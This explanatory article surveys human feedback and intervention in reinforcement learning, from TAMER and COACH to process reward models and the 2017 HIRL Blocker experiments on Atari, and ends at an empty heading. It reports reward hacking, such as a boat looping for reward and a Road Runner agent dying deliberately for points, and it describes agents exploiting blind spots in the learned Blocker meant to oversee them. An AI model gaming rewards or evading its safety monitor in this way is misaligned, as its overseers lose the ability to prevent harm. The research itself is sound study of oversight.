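# Occasional human intervention in reinforcement learning as an alternative to human feedback at every step

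## Who supplies the training signal, and how often

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program tries actions without being told which is right, receives a number afterwards, and shifts toward the actions that earned higher numbers. Researchers have trained game players, robots and the language models behind chatbots this way, and each time somebody had to decide where the numbers would come from. A person can judge everything the program does, or a second program can do the judging. Training can also run largely by itself, with a person occasionally stepping in to give a judgment or correction that shapes much of what follows. Occasional intervention is attractive because people's time is expensive, but it is hard to say how much time it saves.

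### The learning loop

The program that acts is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. In one step, the agent observes its situation (the state), picks an action, and may receive a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, made of many steps. For a robot that carries cups to a kitchen, a step might be a tenth of a second of wheel movement, and an episode might be one trip, which ends when the cup reaches the counter or falls to the floor. For a language model, a step can be one fragment of a word, though engineers sometimes treat the whole reply as a single step. A count of steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a step is defined.

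The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives on the hundredth step counts for about 0.37 of its face value.

A value function estimates the return to expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state. The cup robot may earn a reward only on delivery, but after enough trips the kitchen doorway also acquires a high value, because deliveries tend to follow it. Later, so does the corridor that leads to the doorway. This backward spread can save human labour, since it lets one judgment at the end of an episode change what the agent does hundreds of steps earlier. But it is slow, because when rewards are rare the agent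 needs many episodes to work out which of its actions earned them.

An agent can also learn from steps it did not choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) makes the usual distinction between on-policy algorithms, which train only on steps the current policy has just produced, and off-policy algorithms, which can reuse old steps, or steps from another source, stored in a replay buffer. On-policy training tends to be more stable, but off-policy training gets more out of each sample. Off-policy learning suits human intervention particularly well. If a person takes the controls for five seconds, an off-policy learner can train on those steps repeatedly, even though the policy did not choose the actions.

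### Three arrangements

Per-step feedback requires a person to judge all or nearly all training steps. Occasional intervention requires a person to judge, correct or take over on only a small share of steps, and training runs without human input the rest of the time. An algorithmic reward is computed by a program, which might give +1 for a won game, and no human judges anything during training.

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that even the algorithmic case needs people to pick the problem, choose the actions open to the agent, write the reward function and decide whether the result is fit to deploy. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that Taylor co-wrote, likewise list the reward function among the human jobs that come before learning starts. They are right, but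 the timing of the work affects how much of it is needed. An engineer who spends a week on a reward function spends the same week whether the run lasts a thousand steps or a billion, whereas a person who scores every step has more work the longer the run. However, the engineer may make a mistake in the formula, which the agent may then exploit (reward hacking). Taylor's example is a boat that got stuck in a loop collecting reward and never completed its task.

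Much of reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as occasional intervention, even though it can look automatic. People judge a sample of the agent's behaviour, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their judgments and scores the rest. The agent receives a reward at every step, but all of these rewards derive from a comparatively small number of human judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the agent never waits for the human and the human need not be present continuously, which they consider key to making the approach practical. They also mention an older name, now mostly out of use, for agents that get feedback on only a subset of their experience: semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

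### What a person can give, and where it enters

A reinforcement learning agent receives states and rewards and outputs actions. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes how a person can intervene by altering the states the agent sees, the actions that reach the environment, the rewards that come back, or several of these together. A small program between the agent and the environment consults the human, and the agent cannot tell whether a given reward came from the human or the environment.

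A score can serve as the reward directly, or a reward model can learn to predict it. A comparison ("this clip is better than that one") is not a number, so a reward model has to learn rewards from such comparisons first. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) states the difference formally. If ξ is a stretch of behaviour and r(ξ) its reward, a score f gives an equation, r(ξ) = f, while a preference for ξ₁ over ξ₂ gives only an inequality, r(ξ₁) ≥ r(ξ₂). The inequality carries less information, but the person doesn't have to keep a consistent scale in mind over hundreds of answers.

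A human can veto an action before it reaches the environment. Abel and colleagues give an example on a grid where the reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −200 for entering a lava pit. Whenever the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the action, tells the agent that it is still in the same square, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent learns to avoid the lava without ever entering it.

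A veto can also do harm if the person blocks the best action. Abel and colleagues prove a limit on this harm when the person's estimate of each action's value is off by at most β, and the person blocks only actions that look more than 2β worse than the apparent best. The best action is then never blocked, because at worst the person rates it β too low and another action β too high, a gap of 2β. Every action still allowed is at most 4β worse than the best. For example, if estimates are accurate to within 5 points, the person blocks any action that looks more than 10 points worse than the apparent best, and no remaining action is more than 20 points worse than the true best. The proof assumes that the person's errors have a known maximum, which may not hold for a tired operator.

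In a takeover, the person controls the agent directly. Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, sort human input by who has control: the human during a demonstration, the machine while a human only evaluates it, and each in turn when a human intervenes. A takeover signals that the agent was heading for trouble and also shows it a better course. Waytowich and colleagues propose adding the human's actions to the set of demonstrations and computing a reward from the degree of the intervention.

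People often provide demonstrations before the training loop starts, as complete examples for the policy to imitate. Demonstrations can also help train a reward model. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, suggests assigning demonstrated behaviour the highest possible reward. It treats a correction, meaning an improved version of something the agent just did, as a preference for the improved version over the original.

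Finally, a person can change the reward function itself, and a single edit alters the signal on every later step. One well-studied edit, reward shaping, adds a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and φ is the person's rough rating of how promising each state is. The bonus gives the agent credit for progress before it reaches the goal. The agent loses what it gained from moving to a better-rated state if it goes back, so it gains nothing by going in circles, and the best policy stays the same.

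*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls feedback proactive when the person volunteers it and reactive when the system requests it. For interventions, the corresponding terms are human-gated and learner-gated. Metz and colleagues point out that silence is also informative under proactive feedback, since a person who could have objected and did not may have approved. Silence can be interpreted this way only if the person was watching.

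### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

The common labels for human involvement owe much to the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) calls a weapon human-in-the-loop if it selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, and human-on-the-loop if it does so by itself under an operator who can override it. Out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. By analogy, a person overseeing training is in the loop if every action needs their approval, and on the loop if they watch and can stop the agent.

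Machine learning researchers use "in the loop" more loosely. Taylor applies it to all of reinforcement learning, and Abel and colleagues apply it to any human guidance during training. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a text on trustworthy AI, defines it as the capability for human intervention in every decision, so a system could meet this definition even if nobody ever intervened.

None of these definitions specifies how much work the human does or how well, so comparing training systems requires quantitative measures. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because human supervision was so limited that the weapons were effectively out-of-the-loop. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), writes in guidance on automated decisions that the effectiveness of human oversight depends significantly on its design and on how people carry it out.

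### Counting the labour

The simplest measure of human involvement is the number of judgments (scores, comparisons, vetoes or takeovers) a person supplied. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which a human is in control or has overridden the agent. Watching time is the hours a person must pay attention, whether or not they act. Leverage is the number of agent steps whose training signal depends on one human judgment. High leverage is not necessarily good, because it also means that a mistaken judgment affects more steps.

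The share of failures caught, meaning the fraction of all the agent's failures that the person stopped or marked, measures what the person's labour achieves. It is the hardest of these figures to obtain because the total must include the failures the person missed, which somebody has to find by other means, such as a simulator's log or a later review of recordings. A count of catches alone is not enough, because an inattentive overseer can catch as many failures as an attentive one if the robot fails more often.

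These measures can differ greatly. In a hypothetical example, a robot that trains for a million steps at ten steps a second moves for 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

If a person scores every step at one second each, the scoring takes a million seconds, about 278 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. The robot takes ten steps in the time the person scores one, so it has to pause or the person has to work from recordings. Leverage is 1. The intervention rate is zero because the person never touches the controls, even though this takes more labour than any other way of supervising the run.

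Suppose instead that the person compares a thousand pairs of short clips at four seconds a pair, which takes about 1.1 hours. If a reward model learns from those answers and scores the whole run, leverage is 1,000, and the person can compare the clips whenever convenient.

Suppose the person watches the run live and takes over when the robot gets into trouble, 200 times for five seconds each. The takeovers cover 10,000 steps, an intervention rate of 1%, and total about 17 minutes. Nobody knows in advance when the robot will need help, so the person has to watch for all 28 hours, and the intervention rate understates the time they spend by a factor of 100.

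| How the person supervises the run | Judgments | Intervention rate | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every step | 1,000,000 | 0% | 278 |
| Compares pairs of clips | 1,000 | 0% | 1.1 |
| Watches live and takes over when needed | 200 | 1% | 28 |
| Comes only when the robot calls | 200 | 1% | 1.7 |

Intervention rate and labour need not change together. If the robot improves until it needs help on only 0.1% of steps, hands-on time drops below two minutes, but the person still has to watch for 28 hours. The rate may fall because the robot is making fewer mistakes or because the person has stopped noticing them, as people do when they seldom have to act.

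Live watching also limits training to a speed a person can follow. A simulator that runs a thousand steps a second would finish the million steps in 17 minutes, but it would have to run a hundred times slower for anyone to follow at the robot's pace. Abel and colleagues wrote programs to play the human's part in their experiments because a live human would face a huge amount of work and could slow training unacceptably. Waytowich and colleagues conclude that intervention alone does not scale to tasks where learning takes millions of observations.

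The only change in the table's last row is that the robot decides when the person steps in. It calls for help the same 200 times, and each time the person spends 25 seconds assessing the situation and five seconds driving, for a total of about 1.7 hours. The person can do something else between calls but can no longer catch a failure that the robot does not flag.

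## Feedback at every step: TAMER, COACH, GUIDE and step-labelled reasoning

A person who watches an agent throughout training and judges what it does can teach it a small task in minutes. Knox and Stone (2009) built an early system for this, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent receives no other reward. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

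Knox and Stone assume that a TAMER trainer has already thought about the consequences of an action, as when someone sees a Tetris piece land badly and objects at once, so the agent does not add up future rewards. Per-step feedback of this kind has two main benefits. Each key press labels recent behaviour directly, so the agent does not have to trace a distant reward back to an action. The trainer can also correct a bad habit before the agent has repeated it thousands of times.

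In the original version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. If x is the list of features, w the list of weights and h the trainer's feedback, each press changes the weights by

w ← w + α(h − w·x)x

where α sets the size of the correction. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have looked away or left.

To use the formula, the agent has to work out which action the trainer meant. In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could respond to each placement. But in Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up speed, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and people need at least 200 milliseconds to react. Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and gave each recent step credit equal to the probability that the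 trainer had meant it. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. In the update, x is then the sum of the steps' features, weighted by credit.

Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. The quickest of the four earlier methods that Knox and Stone tabulated had reached 5 by then. Over thousands of games, though, methods with no trainer cleared far more lines, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines a game after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned standard algorithm for about five episodes, after which the two performed about the same. Trainers who had never studied computer science did at least as well as the rest.

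TAMER's weighted sum was too simple for raw screen images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network, most of which was trained beforehand to compress game images. It also stored all feedback so that the network could learn from it repeatedly. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. On average the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did, which suggests that judging a throw is easier than making one. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and such algorithms had also failed at this game in earlier runs of 50 to 100 million steps.

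Warnell and colleagues' trainers watched the whole time rather than intervening occasionally. They pressed a key only about once every 25 steps, but each press applied to everything between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. At 20 steps a second this covers 76 steps, so a typical step received feedback from about three presses. The window had to be wide because trainers waited to see how many pins fell before pressing.

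### Why praise fades

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same state always earns the same feedback. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with online workers, who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two episodes, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, some a mediocre dog that took a detour, and some a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if mediocre and −10.8 if good.

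MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people judge an action relative to what the agent currently does. Reinforcement learning has a quantity for this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of s under the current policy. Suppose the shortest route is worth 8, the detour 6 and the forbidden route 2. Then the detour has an advantage of +4 for the bad dog, 0 for the mediocre dog and −2 for the good dog. The experiment fits this only partly, since people punished the mediocre dog for repeating its earlier behaviour, although its advantage was 0. Perhaps they had lost patience with it. But feedback on the detour was positive for the bad dog and negative for the other two, which rules out a fixed reward for each action.

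The advantage also explains why trainers praise an action less as the agent masters it. As the agent learns to choose a good action nearly every time, V(s) approaches Q(s, a), so the advantage approaches zero. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage therefore saves effort as the agent improves.

A TAMER agent can unlearn a behaviour if its trainer gradually praises it less. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with a burst of rewards that added up to a large number, then taught it to drive forward. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed, so the trainer gave it a single reward, and it drove off. Suppose the robot predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A reward of 1 would lower its prediction for staying, possibly to below 3. An agent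 that adds up feedback as ordinary reward has a similar problem, because the behaviour it has mastered brings less and less reward.

Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, f for the trainer's feedback, π(s, a) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) for the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from gaining weight just because the agent takes them often. Positive feedback of any size makes the action more likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. If feedback equals the advantage on average, the rule is a standard method for maximising return and converges to a local optimum. In practice the trainer has to guess the agent's policy by watching the agent.

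With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while choosing an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied feedback to the action taken six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that these algorithms converge only if trainers give the kind of feedback each algorithm assumes, and that the kind they give can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions.

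### Continuous scores and a learned stand-in

Key presses limit feedback to a few values. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had trainers hover a mouse over a window, and the cursor's position gave a score at every step. They assumed a constant feedback delay of one or two seconds, depending on the game, and added the score to the game's own reward. This treats feedback as reward even though trainers' praise fades over time, but the game's reward does not fade with it.

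Fifty adults with no experience of the system took part, far more than in most earlier studies. They gave ten minutes of feedback on each of three games: bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze, and hide-and-seek against a programmed opponent. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without a trainer, and it reached the algorithm's final level in half the time. It also beat an improved Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, averaged over all 50 trainers. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. The agent made only one decision per roll in this version of the game and received a reward straight after it, so a trainer probably had little to add.

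Zhang, Ji and colleagues also wrote a formula that rewarded the agent for exploring the maze and for approaching its target once the target was in view. They treated the formula as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve, because its rewards had no noise or delay. The 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests had the agents that came closest to this limit. A live trainer may not be worth the effort where an engineer can write such a formula.

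While each person was scoring, a second network learned to predict the scores from the state and action. It then replaced the person for another ten minutes of training, which makes the leverage about 2. The network could in principle be used for much longer but, like TAMER, it predicts one fixed score for each action in each state. Its scores therefore reflect the trainer's standards during those ten minutes, even after the agent has improved beyond them. Zhang, Ji and colleagues inspected its predictions on new episodes and found them sensible, but say that how it produces its scores remains an open question.

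### How long a trainer can keep going

Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further. Other experimenters have also seen feedback decline during training. MacGlashan and colleagues note that this could mean the agent is doing well or the trainer is tired, and an algorithm that receives only the feedback cannot distinguish the two.

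People also differ in how well they train. In Mountain Car, the agents of the five best trainers beat the standard algorithm throughout, while those of the five worst ended up somewhat behind it. One way to allow for mistakes is a 2013 method called Advise, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe. It assumes that the trainer is right with probability C, and rates the chance that an action is correct as

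C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ is the number of "right" labels for that action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the trainer is right 80% of the time, a lead of three "right" labels gives 98% confidence. If the trainer is right only 60% of the time, the same confidence takes a lead of ten. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, so it cannot correct a trainer who misunderstands the task and makes the same mistake every time.

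Run length is the hardest limit to overcome. At Deep TAMER's 20 steps a second, a person would have to watch a run of 50 million steps for 694 hours, or about seventeen 40-hour weeks. The successes of per-step feedback came from tasks that an agent could learn in a few thousand steps.

### Labelling each step of a solution

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, each line of its working can count as a step. People can judge the lines afterwards at their own pace, so there is no reaction delay and no doubt about which step a judgment refers to.

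*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach, known as process supervision, with outcome supervision, which judges only the final answer. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the training labels stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. If each label took ten seconds, which is only a guess, the labelling would have taken about 2,200 hours.

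Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. They compared this model with a reward model trained on final answers. A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the other reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

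The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of step labels. Human labels were too expensive for a fairer test, so Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model to label solutions for smaller models, and trained those models on the same solutions with each kind of supervision. Models trained with step labels performed better at every dataset size. Step labels identify the first mistake in a wrong solution, while an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Step labels also catch faulty reasoning in solutions that reach the right answer.

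However, a 2022 study of grade-school mathematics found little difference in final performance between the two kinds of supervision. And Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so they measured the quality of the signal but not its effect on reinforcement learning.

They also made each label more useful by mostly showing labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In the small-scale experiments, this selection made labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

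### What replaced hand labelling

Even so, few research groups could afford to repeat the exercise, and most turned to automatic labels. In one common method, a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any of these continuations (rollouts) reaches the known answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced the number of rollouts with a binary search, which tests the middle of the solution first and then keeps halving the part that contains the error. With eight rollouts per test, finding the first error in a 16-step solution takes about 32 rollouts, compared with 128 if every step is tested.

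Rollouts measure whether a model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct, since a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after a correct step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on labels from people, a language model acting as judge, and rollouts. They tested how well each reward model found the first error in a solution and how often it picked a right answer out of eight attempts.

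| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1 score, out of 100) | Picking a right answer from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Reward models trained on human labels were clearly the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst at picking answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that the answer-picking test counts a solution as fully correct if it has bad reasoning but the right answer, so a reward model that gives such solutions low scores does worse on the test.

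Human labels soon stopped giving the best results. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues next kept only the examples where the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. Reward models trained on a larger set filtered this way scored 73.5 and 78.3 for finding errors, depending on their size. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored 87.9.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that automatic labels need or their dependence on known answers. *StepWiser* (2025) calls human step labels generally infeasible for larger and more varied datasets, but still relies on checked final answers to train its judges. *ScalePRM* (2025) needs no known answers, because a model checks each step many times independently and the pooled verdicts become the label. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces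 rollouts with a measure of how far each step shifts a model towards the right answer and away from a wrong one, which cuts the time and computation by more than 80%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor known answers.

Some researchers prefer to check steps with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps is opaque and that a model can learn to game it, so it checks whether each operation's inputs and outputs match their declared types. It also cites recent work that trains step judges with formal verification tools. Type checks are hard to game, but they don't measure whether a well-formed step was sensible.

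Automatic labels still contain many errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes rollout labels as often very noisy and highly sensitive to the model that produces the rollouts. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that as feedback depends less on independent evidence, it becomes easier to exploit and its errors become more correlated. If the judge and the model being trained make the same mistakes, more labels from that judge will not reveal them.

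People now tend to check step labels instead of producing them. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions. Researchers relabelled 50 of the system's runs by hand and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write tests that expose software bugs, researchers checked 450 automatic labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. They used the corrected labels only to evaluate the reward model, so any similar errors in the reward model's training data remained.

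## Blocking dangerous actions: the 2017 Atari experiment

Feedback that arrives after an action can't undo it. This hardly matters in Tetris or Bowling, but a robot or a car can do serious harm the first time it tries something. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try a bad action, or one like it, before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a person could prevent every such accident without watching all of the training. They tested their scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), on Atari games, where accidents do no real harm.

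HIRL blocks catastrophic actions and penalizes the agent for them, as Abel and colleagues had described, but the human overseer also sends the game a safe action instead. A catastrophe is whatever the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, so nobody has to define it in advance. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders pointed out that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

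The program stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked the action. After about 4.5 hours the game pauses, and a neural network called the Blocker learns from these labels to predict which actions the person would block. The Blocker then permanently replaces the person and continues to substitute safe actions and apply penalties.

The Blocker scores each proposed action, and the program blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm, so Saunders and colleagues favoured a low threshold, which could be raised until the agent could learn the game. False alarms still do harm because, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out, an imperfect filter can discard the best action along with the bad ones.

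### Three games

Atari agents normally die millions of times without doing any harm, so the researchers had to define certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on Level 1, which mostly means keeping away from the Coyote. The overseer can prevent all of these at the last moment. That isn't true of losing a point in Pong, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would have to play well to spot it.

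Saunders and Sastry oversaw the initial training themselves, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. The Blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL only reduced the death rate, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A few hours of one person's vetoes can therefore prevent catastrophes in several training runs.

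In a shorter version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) estimated the labour this saved in Space Invaders. A person labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours and would have needed 125 hours to supervise the whole run of 5 million frames. The 125-hour figure is consistent with judging one frame in four, which is how often this agent chose an action, because that makes 1.25 million decisions at 10,000 an hour. Supervising the whole run would therefore have taken about 31 times as long, although the game's score still supplied much of the reward.

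### Why penalties alone never reached zero

If agents learned reliably from penalties, the Blocker could be switched off soon after the person stopped supervising. Saunders and colleagues tested this with agents that received the penalties but whose actions were no longer blocked once the person had left. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the total reward an agent could get in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worth causing. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the three games.

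The Pong agent kept forgetting to avoid the forbidden zone. A neural network that trains on new examples can lose what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting (unrelated to the catastrophes in these games). Once the agent avoids the zone, its new experience no longer includes the penalty. Further training adjusts the same weights for other purposes until the zone looks harmless to the agent again and it goes back. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) named the problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push the same boulder uphill forever. They trained a separate "fear" model to predict the probability of an imminent catastrophe and used its output as a penalty.

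Chance, as well as forgetting, could also explain the Pong agent's attempted catastrophes. The agent chose its actions at random according to learned probabilities, so even a well-trained agent would sometimes make a bad choice. To separate the two causes, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the agent attempted a catastrophe while a Blocker was there to stop it. In some runs they made the agent always take its most probable action. In some they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to zero so that the agent could not forget anything.

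| How the agent chose | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probability | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| At random, by learned probability | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, removing the randomness from its choice of actions led it to attempt more catastrophic actions, perhaps because an agent that has forgotten the danger then makes the same mistake every time. Switching off learning cut the attempts by three quarters, and the remaining attempts were due to the randomness. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

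The Blocker is a network that stays fixed once the person leaves, so it does not forget what it learned, unlike the agent, which has to keep learning during training. The Blocker must stay in place for as long as the agent is learning. After training it may be unnecessary, at least in a game as simple as Pong, where the frozen agent never attempted a dangerous action when it always took its most probable action.

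### The gap in the Road Runner Blocker

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could gain points by dying. If it dies at the right moment on Level 1, it repeats part of that level, where it earns more points than on the harder Level 2. Agents were already known to discover this form of reward hacking, and a perfect Blocker would have prevented it.

The first Blocker seemed to work for 16 million frames. Then the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. On video, the researchers saw the agent run along the top of the screen to the top right corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker misclassified it as safe. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different weaknesses in an earlier version of the Blocker.

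One problem is that the person labels a beginner's behaviour, but the Blocker later has to judge an agent with millions of frames of practice. The rewards make this worse. The agent is penalised for deaths that the Blocker recognises but earns points from deaths that the Blocker misses, so training pushes it towards the Blocker's mistakes. A Blocker could be right on nearly every frame in a test set and still fail constantly, because the agent will spend its time on the frames where the Blocker is wrong.

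Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, which added about 7% to the human time. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which still means 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames. The researchers added no new frames, so many of the earlier deaths must have resulted from the overseers' labeling mistakes, which the Blocker had copied and applied to millions of frames.

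### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

The person's time depends on how many observations the Blocker needs. If t is the average time to judge one observation, and N_all is the number of observations in the training set, the cost is

C = t × N_all

Most observations are safe, and the Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic ones. Let N be that number, and let ρ be the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones. Then N_all = ρ × N, and

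C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and training the Blocker required 120 catastrophic examples. The total human time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The person intervened on only 0.6% of observations but had to look at all of them.

The ratio was this low because an untrained agent kept steering into the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay out, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was already this careful would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 67 forty-hour weeks. At a tenth of a second per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the human limit, it would still have taken two weeks without a break.

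The Blocker learns from examples of catastrophic actions that the agent attempts. The agent is penalised for each blocked action, so it learns to attempt fewer of them, and the overseer has to wait longer for each new example. Saunders and colleagues warn that algorithms that learn from less data could therefore increase the human labour.

In Space Invaders, the agent learned to avoid penalties before the person had seen enough examples of forbidden shots. The agent starts on the left, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the far left, where it couldn't hit anything forbidden. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the person had no shots there to veto. Collecting enough examples this way would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

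That technique is harder to use when the dangers appear deep in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms and can die by falling from ledges. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch them for a year or more. At the Pong overseer's pace, it would take about two and a half years of watching around the clock. They concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments.

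### What an override teaches the learner

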